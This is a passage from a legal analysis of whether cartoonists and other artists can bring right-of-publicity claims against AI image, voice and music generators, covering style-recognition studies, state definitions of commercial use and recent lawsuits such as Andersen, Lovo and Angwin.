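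Neither study asked people to name or match an artist. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested matching on 30 people with no special training. Each question showed one picture and four possible matches, only one of them by the same artist, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Only one of the automatic methods did worse than the people. The pictures were genuine works, and an imitation is presumably harder to match. On a harder test with 1,119 artists, the researchers' own software found the right one just under 65% of the time, and it regularly confused Monet with Alfred Sisley and Picasso with Georges Braque.

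Larger and more recent studies have instead tested whether people can tell human-made pictures from AI-made ones. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), thousands of people sorted about 50 pictures and were right about 61% of the time. About 600 people did a similar exercise with 20 pictures for *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025). This task doesn't show whether people can identify a particular artist's work, so the results don't help an artist who claims that the public recognizes his style.

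*Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) covers 128 named painters, but the judges were AI models, and their success varied a great deal with the system that made the pictures. It also reports that when an image generator recreated Van Gogh paintings that include a sky, it often added the swirls of *The Starry Night*, even where the original had none. The public might recognise such a picture more easily than a lesser-known Van Gogh, because it exaggerates what people already associate with him. A generator's imitation of a cartoonist could exaggerate familiar features in the same way.

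A classifier's high accuracy shows that an artist's pictures have something consistent about them that separates them from those of other artists on a list. That is some evidence that distinctive styles exist, but weak evidence that the public would notice them. The software chooses from names that the researchers have supplied, while someone scrolling past a cartoon has to think of the artist unaided. The software may also rely on things other than style, such as an artist's favourite subjects or a signature. Low accuracy is just as inconclusive, because a program can miss a style that a devoted reader would recognise at once.

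Recognition by a particular group of people also matters in publicity law. The Waits jury had to consider listeners who knew his voice, and the appeals court declined to adopt a rule that a singer recognised only by his own fans is not "widely known". Thirty untrained volunteers are therefore the wrong people to ask about a cartoonist. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would show regular New Yorker readers a mixture of unsigned AI cartoons and real ones by several artists, and ask who drew each of them without offering any names.

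### From a recognisable style to a legal right

Even if such a survey found that most readers attributed an unsigned ChatGPT cartoon to Loper, it wouldn't follow that the law should let him control the style. A face usually belongs to one person, but several artists can legitimately have much the same style. If software confuses Monet with Sisley, a right for Monet over his style would have let him restrict Sisley's work too, and in California it would have lasted for 70 years after Monet's death. A request for a "New Yorker-style cartoon" raises the same difficulty, because dozens of cartoonists share that style.

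A court would also have to describe the style clearly enough for others to avoid it. Moayeri and colleagues wrote a vocabulary of 260 terms for describing art and asked groups of three people whether a particular term fitted a picture. All three agreed in only 51% of cases.

Yi would protect only the combination of stylistic elements, by analogy with architecture. American copyright covers a building's overall form and the arrangement of its parts, but not columns, arches or art deco in general. In the same way, Van Gogh could not have owned swirling brushstrokes or bright colours, but he might have owned his way of combining them. The analogy is of limited help because an architect's arrangement belongs to one building, which a judge can look at, while an artist's style is whatever hundreds of pictures have in common, and it changes as the artist gets older.

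A more promising answer is to limit what the right forbids. Voices can be imitated too, and Carter sang Waits's songs with his own band for years without anyone stopping him. His imitation became a legal problem only when a company used it to sell corn chips. A right in style could have a similar limit.

Adobe, which sells image-editing software and an image generator, proposed something like this in 2023. The Fashion Law, a legal news site, reports that Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, called for a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, or FAIR Act, directed at intentional impersonation for commercial gain. It would apply to someone who typed an artist's name into a prompt and sold the result as that artist's work, but not to someone who explored and built on another artist's style and sold the work under their own name.

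These limits address much of the concern about other artists, but they also exclude most of what has happened to the cartoonists. The Parton fan typed no cartoonist's name and apparently made no money. OpenAI makes money from ChatGPT, but no press report suggests that it set out to impersonate Loper. In Rao's example, the blame falls on the person who writes the prompt, which benefits the companies that sell the tools.

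Rao also raised the idea of a federal right at a Senate hearing that year. Another witness, the Emory law professor Matthew Sag, supported a national right of publicity that would protect "inherently personal characteristics", such as a distinctive appearance or voice. Noonan had drawn roughly the same line in *Midler*.

The US Copyright Office took a similar position in July 2024, in the first part of its report on copyright and AI. It recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance. Many artists had asked for protection of their styles as well. The Office took their fear of endless cheap imitations seriously, but it advised Congress to leave style out for now because it thought artists already had several remedies. Copyright applies if a generated picture copies protected parts of a particular work,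 federal law prohibits misleading the public about who made or endorsed a product, and state publicity law had helped singers such as Midler. The Office also saw good policy reasons not to create anything like a property right in style, since artists have always learned from one another. It was willing to reconsider if existing laws proved inadequate.

The policy reasons are the stronger part of the case for separating style from identity. *Midler* is little help to an illustrator because it concerns a voice, and at the Waits trial two years later the singer's own lawyer conceded that even a singer's style was free to copy. Congress could try to protect other artists by restricting only AI imitations. But many artists now use AI tools in their own work, so the line between AI and human imitation would be hard to police.

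A technical scheme might avoid the question of whether style is identity. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, all at Sony AI, accept that an artist's signature style is hard to define and that copyright is unlikely to protect it. They propose software that checks each request, when a user makes it, against conditions the artist has set. An artist might allow educational uses and refuse commercial ones, and the system would assume a refusal from anyone who had not agreed. This could work well when a user asks for a Brendan Loper cartoon, but it would be less likely to catch the Parton fan's request, which mentioned only a magazine.

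## What state law counts as commercial use

The signature BLOPER identifies one person, so a claim over it avoids most of the trouble with a claim over style. Loper would still have to show that somebody used the signature commercially. States define commercial use differently, and together their definitions cover three situations. A bakery that printed the signature in a newspaper advertisement would be using it to advertise. If the bakery piped the signature onto cakes and sold them, it would be putting Loper's identity on a product. If the baker signed Loper's name to a letter to get a table at a full restaurant, she would gain an advantage without advertising or selling anything.

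### The wording in New York, California and Illinois

| Source of law | Wording | Advertising | Things sold | Any advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 51 | "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade" | Yes | Yes, as "trade" | No |
| California, section 3344 | "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", or for advertising or selling goods or services | Yes | Yes, but services only if the name helps to advertise or sell them | No |
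| California common law | "to defendant's advantage, commercially or otherwise" | Yes | Disputed | Yes, on its wording |
| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | "on or in connection with the offering for sale or sale of" goods or services, or for advertising or fundraising | Yes | Yes, including services | No |

New York judges treat advertising and trade as separate questions. In *Lahiri v. Daily Mirror, Inc.* (1937), a Sunday newspaper had illustrated an article about the Indian rope trick with a photograph of a musician. Justice Bernard Shientag found no use for advertising, because the photograph did not appear in an advertisement or help to solicit customers, and he separately found no use for trade. A name attached to something for sale is a clearer case of trade, as with the 25-cent embroidery pattern that used Harry Neyland's name.

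California's *Civil Code section 3344* covers a name used on or in "products, merchandise, or goods", but only the part about advertising adds "services". The statute therefore reaches a company that advertises a service with Loper's name, but it doesn't clearly reach a company whose service merely puts the name into something it produces. This gap matters for ChatGPT, which most people would call a service.

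The words about products apply even when there is no advertising. In 2001 the California Supreme Court interpreted the same phrase in the state's statute for dead celebrities, which legislators modelled on section 3344. The artist Gary Saderup sold lithographs and T-shirts bearing his drawing of the Three Stooges, and argued that the statute applied only to advertising and endorsements. The court disagreed, because prints and shirts are products and the Stooges' likeness was on them.

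California's common law is broader still on paper. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, applies the same claim to anyone who uses another person's name for his own benefit, even if the benefit isn't commercial. That would include the baker at the restaurant. A plaintiff also doesn't have to show an apparent endorsement. Clint Eastwood sued the *National Enquirer* over an article headlined "Clint Eastwood in a Love Triangle with Tanya Tucker", which didn't suggest that he recommended the newspaper. The court held that the *Enquirer* had still gained an advantage to the extent that his name and photograph attracted readers.

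Section 5 of the Illinois act, *765 ILCS 1075/5*, defines a commercial purpose as "the public use or holding out of an individual's identity" in connection with a sale, an advertisement or fundraising. This avoids California's difficulty with services. But the use has to be public, so a picture that goes only to the person who asked for it might not qualify. The Illinois legislature did not change this definition when it amended the act in 2024 to address AI.

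### Why a profit motive is not enough

A company's hope of making money does not by itself make its use of a name commercial. If it did, a newspaper would need consent from everyone it wrote about. The *Restatement* uses a newspaper as its example of a business whose profits do not turn every name it prints into a commercial use. Under section 3344's similar direct-connection rule, the use must be "so directly connected" with commercial sponsorship or paid advertising that it required consent.

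*Newcombe v. Adolph Coors Co.* (1998) shows what a direct connection is. *Sports Illustrated* ran an advertisement for Killian's Irish Red with a drawing of an old-time baseball game. Don Newcombe, a former star pitcher and a recovering alcoholic, recognised himself in the pitcher's windup, as did his family and former teammates. The Ninth Circuit let his claim against Coors continue because the drawing helped sell Coors's beer. It rejected his claim against Time, the magazine's publisher, because Time was paid for the page regardless of who was in the drawing.

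Being close to an advertisement doesn't create a connection either. In 2010 a California appeals court ruled against indie musicians whose bands appeared, along with more than 100 others, in a *Rolling Stone* feature that shared a fold-out with a two-page cigarette advertisement. The court saw no precedent for treating the feature as commercial because of the advertisement next to it.

Incidental use is a separate defence, strongest in New York, and it depends on how much the name matters to the work it appears in. In *Damron v. Doubleday, Doran & Co.* (1928), a man sued because a novel of almost 400 pages mentioned his name once. The publisher was selling the book, but one mention was too slight to count. In *Beverley v. Women's Med. Ctr* (1991), a for-profit clinic had put a doctor's name, photograph and title in a promotional calendar, and she was one of only two people it identified as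 medical doctors. New York's highest court held that her identity was central to the calendar's commercial message, because the clinic was promoting medical services.

California's statute uses "incidental" more narrowly, for employees pictured in their employer's advertisements. If an employee's picture is incidental to the advertisement, as when a worker stands in the background of a photograph of a machine, the law presumes that the employer's failure to get consent was not a knowing use. The employee can try to prove otherwise.

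### Names inside digital products

Most of these rules developed around print, where an advertisement is usually easy to tell from an article. Online, a person's name may be part of the service itself, and judges applying California law have reached different results in such cases.

The easiest case for the plaintiffs was *Fraley v. Facebook, Inc.* (2011), which came before Judge Lucy Koh in the federal trial court for Northern California. In January 2011 Facebook began turning its members' activity into advertisements called Sponsored Stories, and members could not opt out of the feature altogether. Angel Fraley, who used the name Angel Frolicker on the site, clicked "Like" on the page of the language-software company Rosetta Stone to get a free demonstration. Her friends then saw her profile picture beside the company's logo, with the sentence "Angel Frolicker likes Rosetta Stone". According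 to the complaint, Facebook had found that members were twice as likely to remember these advertisements and three times as likely to buy the product.

Koh refused to dismiss the claim under section 3344. Facebook argued that the posts were newsworthy and that members had consented and suffered no injury, but at that stage it did not dispute that it had used their names to its own advantage. *Fraley* therefore illustrates direct connection well but is weak authority for harder cases, because nobody argued the point. The parties proposed a settlement in June 2012, according to a timeline by the Digital Media Law Project.

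In *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), Jason Cross, a country rapper who performs as Mikel Knight, sued Facebook over pages that its users had made about him. Knight promoted his music through contractors who toured the country in vans. In June 2014 two of the drivers fell asleep at the wheel within a week of each other, and two people died. Someone, apparently connected with the victims, created a Facebook page called "Families Against Mikel Knight", which Facebook refused to remove. Knight argued, among other things, that Facebook was profiting from his name by running advertisements beside the page.

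The trial judge thought this was enough for a publicity claim. The EFF (2017), a digital-rights group, warned that on this reasoning every depiction of a real person on social media could support a lawsuit. California's Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge and ordered him to strike the whole complaint. It held that Facebook had not used Knight's name, because its users had written the pages. It also found no commercial advantage, because none of the advertisements mentioned him. The judges thought Facebook's benefit was even more remote than Time's in the Newcombe case, where the advertisement had at least depicted Newcombe. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reports that the state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

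The law professor Eric Goldman joined a brief supporting Facebook and welcomed the result. But in his blog post *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Failure to Remove User Pages* (2017), he called publicity law "a doctrinal mess" and doubted that later courts would handle advertising-supported material as well as this one had.

One passage in *Cross* goes further than the case required. Knight had argued that a commercial use under section 3344 need not involve advertising or endorsement, and the court called this "simply incorrect". But when it quoted the statute, it left out "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", the words under which Saderup had lost. The omission made no difference to Knight, who was not complaining about a product with his name on it. A cartoonist who did have that complaint could fairly reply that an intermediate court can't overrule the state's Supreme Court by leaving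 out a phrase.

*Brooks v. Thomson Reuters Corporation* (2021) concerned the use of names in the product itself. Thomson Reuters sells access to CLEAR, a database of dossiers on millions of people. Cat Brooks and Rasheed Shabazz, two civil rights activists in California, objected that the company was selling their dossiers without their consent. According to their complaint, Shabazz's file wrongly listed him as divorced and as having failed to pay child support.

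Judge Edward Chen agreed that Thomson Reuters had used the plaintiffs' identities, because it had compiled the dossiers itself. He also agreed that the plaintiffs did not need to show an endorsement. Their names attracted customers to the dossiers, much as Eastwood's name had attracted readers. But he dismissed the publicity claims because the personal information was itself the product, while in virtually every earlier case the defendant had used a name to promote a separate product. Only subscribers who had paid to find out about the plaintiffs saw the dossiers. Chen allowed a claim under California's unfair competition law to continue.

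*Martinez v. ZoomInfo Technologies Inc* (2022) also concerned a database, which covered 125 million business professionals. When someone searched for Kim Carter Martinez, ZoomInfo displayed a free "teaser profile" with some information about her and offered full access to paying subscribers. Martinez was not a customer and had not consented. Judge Marsha Pechman, of the federal trial court in Seattle, refused to dismiss Martinez's claim. She found that ZoomInfo was using Martinez's identity to advertise subscriptions, a use she described as purely commercial, and that Martinez did not have to show a false endorsement.

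The appeal did not settle whether Pechman was right about this. In *Martinez v. ZoomInfo Tech. Inc* (2023), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld her ruling, but on a procedural ground. In January 2024 the court vacated that opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, according to the News Media Alliance. The First Amendment Coalition reports that the hearing did not take place as planned because the parties expected to settle. That July the Ninth Circuit let a similar suit against the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet continue, again on a procedural ground, according to IP Update's *Golden State of Mind* (2024).

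*Brooks* and *ZoomInfo* are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest, because ZoomInfo used Martinez's name to advertise its service, while the names in CLEAR were part of the product being sold. Chen seems to have seen it that way, since less than three months after *Brooks* he allowed a publicity claim against another company, PeopleConnect, that had advertised its service with people's likenesses. Oddly, this distinction means a company needs someone's consent to show a stranger a few facts about them for free, but not to sell the stranger the whole file.

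Chen concluded that selling the file might be a gross invasion of privacy but did not violate the right of publicity. That fits the history of the right, which began with cases about flour posters and chewing-gum cards. It fits the phrase "commercially or otherwise" less well, because selling a person's dossier is plainly to the seller's advantage. Chen is a federal trial judge, so his reading of California law does not bind the state's courts. *Cross* binds California's trial courts but doesn't address a company that puts a person's name into its own product.

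### Where the BLOPER cartoon fits

An advertising claim would fail on the known facts. The fan posted the cartoon as a tribute, and no press report suggests that OpenAI used it in a promotion. The result would be different if OpenAI displayed a cartoon signed BLOPER among its sample images or in an app-store listing, because that would resemble Facebook's use of Fraley's name.

Loper's lawyer might instead argue that a free ChatGPT picture, like ZoomInfo's teaser, is a sample that encourages people to subscribe, but the comparison is strained. People who saw Martinez's profile had searched for her, and ZoomInfo was offering them more information about her. The Parton fan had not asked for Loper and saw his name only once the picture existed, so the name can't have attracted her to the service and at most made the sample more convincing.

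A claim that the signature is on a product depends on who is selling what. Anyone who sold mugs printed with the cartoon would be putting Loper's identity on goods under California law, selling goods in connection with it under Illinois law, and using it for trade under New York law. In New York, Loper would still have to get past the rule about pen names. No such seller has appeared in the press reports.

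OpenAI's position is less clear, because it sells access to a system that makes pictures. In California, Loper could argue that each picture is a product, like one of Saderup's prints, or that ChatGPT itself is a product with his signature in it. OpenAI would reply that it provides a service and that section 3344 mentions services only in connection with advertising and selling. A picture made by a software developer who pays OpenAI per image would be a better test case than one made in an ordinary chat.

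The distinction in *Brooks* might even help Loper. Chen objected that the information for sale was about the plaintiffs themselves. A cartoon of Dolly Parton in heaven is not information about Loper, so his name is attached to something separate from him. He would still have to show that his name helped promote the cartoon.

Illinois's definition includes services, which removes one argument for OpenAI, but it requires a public use. OpenAI delivered the picture only to the fan, who then showed it to everyone else. OpenAI also has an argument in New York that courts have had little reason to consider. *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 51* allows a company to transfer "any material containing such name" to someone who will use it lawfully. The provision seems written for photograph agencies, but its words could also cover a company that gives a picture to a fan who then posts a noncommercial joke.

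Loper's best argument on commercial use is under California's common law, because he would only need to show that the defendant gained an advantage, "commercially or otherwise". A signature makes an imitation New Yorker cartoon look finished and authentic, which helps a company that competes on how well its pictures match what people ask for. OpenAI would have more trouble than Facebook blaming its users, since its own system drew the signature. The fan gained attention on social media, which "or otherwise" could also cover, although a court seems very unlikely to penalise a tribute.

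But a judge who followed *Cross* would look for a benefit that came from the name itself, not from ChatGPT's general popularity. A judge who followed *Brooks* would ask what the signature promoted. Loper could answer with evidence that users preferred signed cartoons to unsigned ones, or that OpenAI's own testers rated them higher. No such evidence is public, so he would need to get far enough in a lawsuit to demand OpenAI's records. Judges have started to rule on related arguments in suits against AI companies.

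OpenAI would probably also call the signature incidental because it is only a few letters in the corner of one picture. But a signature's importance depends little on its size, because it tells viewers who made the picture, much as Dr Beverley's name and title told the calendar's readers who provided the clinic's medical care. A name on a book spine in the background of the cartoon would be closer to the single mention in the novel.

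### Which state's law a court would choose

A cartoonist can't get California's broader rule simply by suing in San Francisco. Each court follows its own state's method for choosing which state's law applies, and for publicity claims that is often the law of the place where the plaintiff lives. When Ginger Rogers, who lived in Oregon, sued in New York over the title of a Federico Fellini film, the federal appeals court there looked to Oregon law for her publicity claim. Pechman, whose court was in Washington, applied California law to a Californian's claim.

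California's courts choose which state's law applies by comparing the interests of the states involved. A New York cartoonist could argue that California has an interest in how a company based there behaves. OpenAI would answer that New York has decided how much protection its own residents should have. New York's section 51 also covers only names used "within this state", but a post that spreads nationwide should easily meet that condition. A clause in OpenAI's terms that applies California law to its users wouldn't help the cartoonist, because the cartoonist is not suing as a user.

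New York law would most likely apply to a cartoonist who lives in New York, and it is less favourable to the cartoonist than Illinois or California law. A cartoonist in Chicago could probably rely on the Illinois act, and one in Los Angeles on both California claims.

### Newer laws on digital replicas

Legislators worried about cloned voices and faked videos have begun to drop the commercial-use requirement, but the laws that drop it protect fewer kinds of identity.

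Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect in July 2024. According to the law firm Skadden's *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024), the state's previous law covered only uses "in advertising", and the new one extends to any unauthorised "commercial use". Orrick, another law firm, more specifically lists advertising, fundraising and merchandising.

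Tennessee's *ELVIS Act* also contains two provisions that aren't limited to advertising or sales. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public is liable if they know that the person did not authorise it. So is anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, a guide for lawyers, notes that this reaches the developers of voice-cloning tools as well as the people who use them.

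Neither provision would help Loper. Both leave out names and signatures, and copying particular people is not ChatGPT's primary purpose. The act covers names only in its part on advertising, fundraising and merchandising, so he would still have to prove a commercial use. Parton's heirs have a better argument from the text, because the cartoon shows her likeness and the act extends to people who have died. They would face free-speech objections that Loper would not, since the picture is a joke about a famous singer.

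The Illinois amendments, in force since January 2025, are more detailed. Under section 30(b) of the act, as amended by the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836*, nobody may knowingly distribute a sound recording or audiovisual work with actual knowledge that it contains an unauthorised digital replica. A plaintiff does not have to prove a commercial purpose. But the definition of a digital replica contains several conditions, and a signed cartoon fails most of them:

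- The replica must represent a person's "voice, image, or likeness". The same act lists signatures when it defines identity, so their absence here looks deliberate.
- It must be part of a sound recording or an audiovisual work. A still cartoon is neither.
- A reasonable person must believe that it is the voice, image or likeness of that particular individual.

The definition refers to the image "of an actual individual", and a signature is not a picture of the person who writes it, so a picture of Loper's signature is not his "image". If ChatGPT had made an animated film with BLOPER in the corner instead of a picture, the film would be an audiovisual work but still wouldn't contain a replica of Loper.

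He would keep his ordinary claim under section 30(a) of the Illinois act, which covers signatures and requires a commercial purpose. The act exempts the use of someone's name in "truthfully identifying the person as the author" of a work, but that exemption can't protect a false signature.

Congress is considering a national version, the NO FAKES Act of 2026, which would protect everyone's voice and visual likeness from unauthorised AI copies, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the people depicted had not licensed.

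The Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously on 18 June to advance the NO FAKES Act (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Some senators had raised First Amendment concerns that they hoped to resolve before the full Senate voted (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, 2026). In July, Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) described the bill as moving to the full Senate, the last step reported as of early December. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

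Even if it passed, the bill would probably not cover a drawn signature, because a signature is not a voice or a visual likeness in the ordinary sense of those words. The version senators introduced in 2025 covered still images, unlike the Illinois ban, and it did not require the person who distributed a replica to profit from it. But it applied only to highly realistic representations of someone's voice or visual likeness. It would have covered a fake video of Loper at his desk drawing Parton's arrival in heaven, but not the cartoon with his name on it.

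## Commercial use tested in lawsuits against AI companies

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen brought a right of publicity claim against the makers of image generators, and it failed for lack of facts about commercial use. Andersen, who lives in Oregon, sued three companies in January 2023 together with the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. Stability AI had made Stable Diffusion and sold credits for creating pictures with it. DeviantArt, a website where artists share their work, had added a generator built on Stable Diffusion for paying customers. Midjourney charged for its own generator, which the artists believed also relied on Stable Diffusion.

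Most of the lawsuit concerned copyright, but the artists also sued under section 3344 and California's common law. On 30 October 2023 Judge William Orrick (2023), in *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, dismissed both publicity claims but let the artists plead them again.

### Names and faces in advertising

The artists initially argued under the statute that the companies had knowingly used their names by letting users ask for art "in the style of" those names. They also initially claimed a common-law right in their "artistic identities", and alleged that the companies had violated it by letting users request pictures in the manner of those identities. The common-law theory would have protected a style even if no name appeared on the picture.

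The companies objected that the artists were really making a copyright claim, and the judge thought the objection was strong. In their written replies, the artists stopped relying on "artistic identities" and said both claims were about their names. At the hearing, their lawyers narrowed the claims again, to the use of the names to advertise and promote the three companies' products.

That was the most familiar kind of publicity claim, but it required an advertisement. The artists had alleged in general terms that the companies advertised their ability to produce art in the plaintiffs' styles. Judge Orrick found no facts suggesting that any of the companies had used any of the three artists' names to advertise or sell a generator, or that a prompt containing one of those names would produce a picture that people familiar with the artist could mistake for the artist's own work. The artists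 had weakened their case on the second point by conceding that an output was unlikely to closely match any picture in the training data.

It was not enough that all three companies charged for access to their generators. The judge told the artists to plead facts about each company's use of each artist's name "in connection with advertising specifically and any other commercial interests". The last four words leave room for a claim that doesn't involve advertising, though he gave no example of one.

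The artists also said they did not object to users typing their names into prompts. They objected to the companies' earlier decisions, alleging that Midjourney had designed its generator to respond to the name of any artist in its training data and that DeviantArt had deliberately referred to them by name in its generator's prompts. The concession made sense because Facebook had defeated Mikel Knight partly by pointing out that its users had written the pages about him. But it also gave up the only use of the names that anyone could easily demonstrate. When the artists filed a new complaint, they replaced the publicity claims with federal claims against Midjourney.

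Loper has some of the facts that Andersen lacked. Strangers asked him whether he had drawn the Parton cartoon, and the fan's prompt didn't name him. The judge's main objection would still apply, because Loper would also have to connect the signature to how OpenAI advertises or sells ChatGPT.

In *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* (2023), Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the company behind the app Reface. The app lets users put their own faces on the bodies of people in photographs and video clips, including Young's. The free version stamps the result with the app's watermark, and users pay for a subscription to remove it. Young alleged that the free pictures were advertisements for the paid service. NeoCortext relied mainly on free speech and copyright preemption. Judge Wesley Hsu, of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, refused to dismiss Young's claim under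 section 3344.

A watermarked preview shows the user what a subscription would buy, and when the user shares it, other people see the app's name. Young therefore didn't need to find a separate advertisement with his face in it. The ruling means only that his allegations, if true, could support a claim, but Andersen's claim did not reach that point.

Businesses outside AI have settled similar lawsuits. Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row* reports a preliminary settlement between Spokeo, which sells information about people, and plaintiffs from nine states. The plaintiffs complained that Spokeo used their information in free "teaser" profiles to sell subscriptions, a complaint similar to Kim Carter Martinez's against ZoomInfo. A settlement sets no precedent, and a company may settle a weak claim to save legal fees, but the $10 million amount suggests that Spokeo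 thought it could lose.

A free ChatGPT picture could work like a Reface preview if a user on the free plan asked for a cartoon in Brendan Loper's style, got one signed BLOPER, and then saw an offer to pay for more pictures. Loper's claim would be close to Young's because the user, unlike the Parton fan, had asked for something of Loper's and received it in the free sample.

### Identity as part of what the company sells

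A company can also build a person's identity into its product. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that Lovo, which sold AI voice-overs, did this with their voices. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), people who turned out to be Lovo employees hired the actors through the freelance website Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. Lovo then allegedly cloned their voices and offered the clones to customers of its product, Genny, under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

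The law firm Fredrikson reports that one of the actors learned of the cloning when he heard his cloned voice narrating part of a podcast. The actors also allege that Lovo marketed the clones to paying subscribers and described its copies as "practically indistinguishable" from real voices.

On 10 July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken of the federal trial court in Manhattan let the actors' publicity and contract claims against Lovo proceed but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), he held that the actors had adequately alleged an unauthorised use of their voices under sections 50 and 51. He was ruling on Lovo's motion to dismiss, for which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he did not decide whether Lovo had cloned the actors' voices.

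The Lovo ruling matters to New York cartoonists because the judge applied New York's statute. The judge allowed a claim based on allegations that Lovo's customers were paying for the voices themselves. Judge Chen reached the opposite result in *Brooks*, but under California law.

Lovo allegedly sold the actors' real voices under false names, while ChatGPT put Loper's real name on a drawing Loper didn't make. New York's law covers both names and voices, so neither difference rules out a claim. But Lovo's customers could choose the voice called Kyle Snow for how it sounded, whereas ChatGPT's customers don't choose the BLOPER signature from a list.

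Lehrman and Sage amended their complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Lerhman v. Lovo*. Lovo asked the court to dismiss it, and a hearing was set for 16 June 2026. Before the hearing, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and a trustee sells its assets, and the judge paused the case. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The July 2025 ruling may therefore remain the court's only ruling on the publicity claims.

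The journalist Julia Angwin sued Superhuman, which owns the writing software Grammarly, in the same Manhattan court on 11 March 2026. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), concerns Expert Review, a tool Grammarly launched in August 2025 for paying subscribers at $12 a month. When a customer uploaded some writing, Grammarly displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then showed short comments beside particular passages, each with the name of a real person.

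Those people included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Angwin. The tool showed a description of Angwin's career beside her name and attributed comments to her that she had not written, including "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake". Angwin alleges that Superhuman never asked her or the hundreds of other experts for permission. She learned of the tool from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, two days before she sued.

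*Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) describes the issue as what happens when a person's identity "becomes part of what is being sold". On the facts alleged, Angwin has the stronger argument on this issue, because the names were the reason for Expert Review to exist. Without them, the tool would give customers only ordinary computer-generated advice, which Grammarly already offered.

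It is less clear how much the names in Expert Review contributed to sales. The $12 plan also included tone suggestions, rewriting help and plagiarism checks, so many customers may have subscribed without caring about Expert Review. Angwin alleges that Superhuman used the tool to sell more subscriptions and earned millions of dollars from plans that included it. She makes the second allegation "upon information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but can't yet prove. She also doesn't identify an advertisement that used her name. Superhuman's lawyers could compare her complaint with Andersen's, though Andersen had no equivalent of the paid screen showing Angwin's name and career.

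Superhuman says the claims are "without merit" and that the tool had "very little usage", according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. Low usage would reduce what Angwin could recover, but it is a weak defense against liability in New York. A plaintiff there has to show that the company used her name for trade, which includes using it in a product that sells badly.

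The company's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, has also defended the tool as a form of attribution. The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers* describes a podcast interview in which the host, Nilay Patel, whose own name had appeared in the tool, kept asking how much Superhuman should pay him for it. Mehrotra replied that people whose work is used should be credited. But Grammarly generated new advice and put Angwin's name beside it, and she says she may disagree with some of that advice. Mehrotra's answer would be fair if the tool had quoted something she wrote and named her as its author. ClaimDepot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists' names without consent* reports that the tool carried a notice disclaiming endorsement. Such a notice might help against a claim of false endorsement, but it would matter less to a publicity claim.

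Angwin's case could also affect which state's law a New York cartoonist can use. She lives in New York but has also sued under California law, because she alleges that Superhuman built the tool and used the names at its headquarters in San Francisco, where OpenAI is also based. If the judge allows her California claims, Loper could cite that decision to argue for California's looser common-law test. His request would be unusual, since courts in New York have tended to apply the law of the plaintiff's home state. Superhuman has withdrawn Expert Review, and the court appears not to have ruled on any of Angwin's claims as of early December 2026.

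The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno, which sells an AI music generator, on 31 August 2026. Their proposed class action in Massachusetts, *Isbell v. Suno, Inc* (2026), relies on the publicity laws of many states. They allege that a user can type only a musician's name and receive a song, a written description and a cover picture that all evoke that musician.

They say Suno makes money from this in several ways. It sells subscriptions, expects $1 billion in revenue by 2028, and announced in June 2026 that it had raised $400 million at a $5.4 billion valuation. A user on the free plan who types a name gets two complete songs from an older model and two excerpts from the newest one, and has to subscribe to hear the rest. If that is right, the excerpts promote the paid plan much as Reface's watermarked pictures did.

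The musicians' lawyers ran many of these tests, and some results pointed to a particular artist. When they typed "Michael Jackson" with a space between each letter, Suno produced two songs titled "Glovebox Moonwalk", each with a white glove on the cover. The legal name of the rapper Common, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, produced a song whose chorus repeats the name. Other results show little beyond genre. Carly Simon's name produced "1970s soft rock", and Mavis Staples's produced gospel with a picture of shoes and coffee. Suno could reply that its system reflects only common knowledge about the artists, and that the law doesn't protect a genre. The musicians agree that genres aren't protected and say they claim no rights in any style of music.

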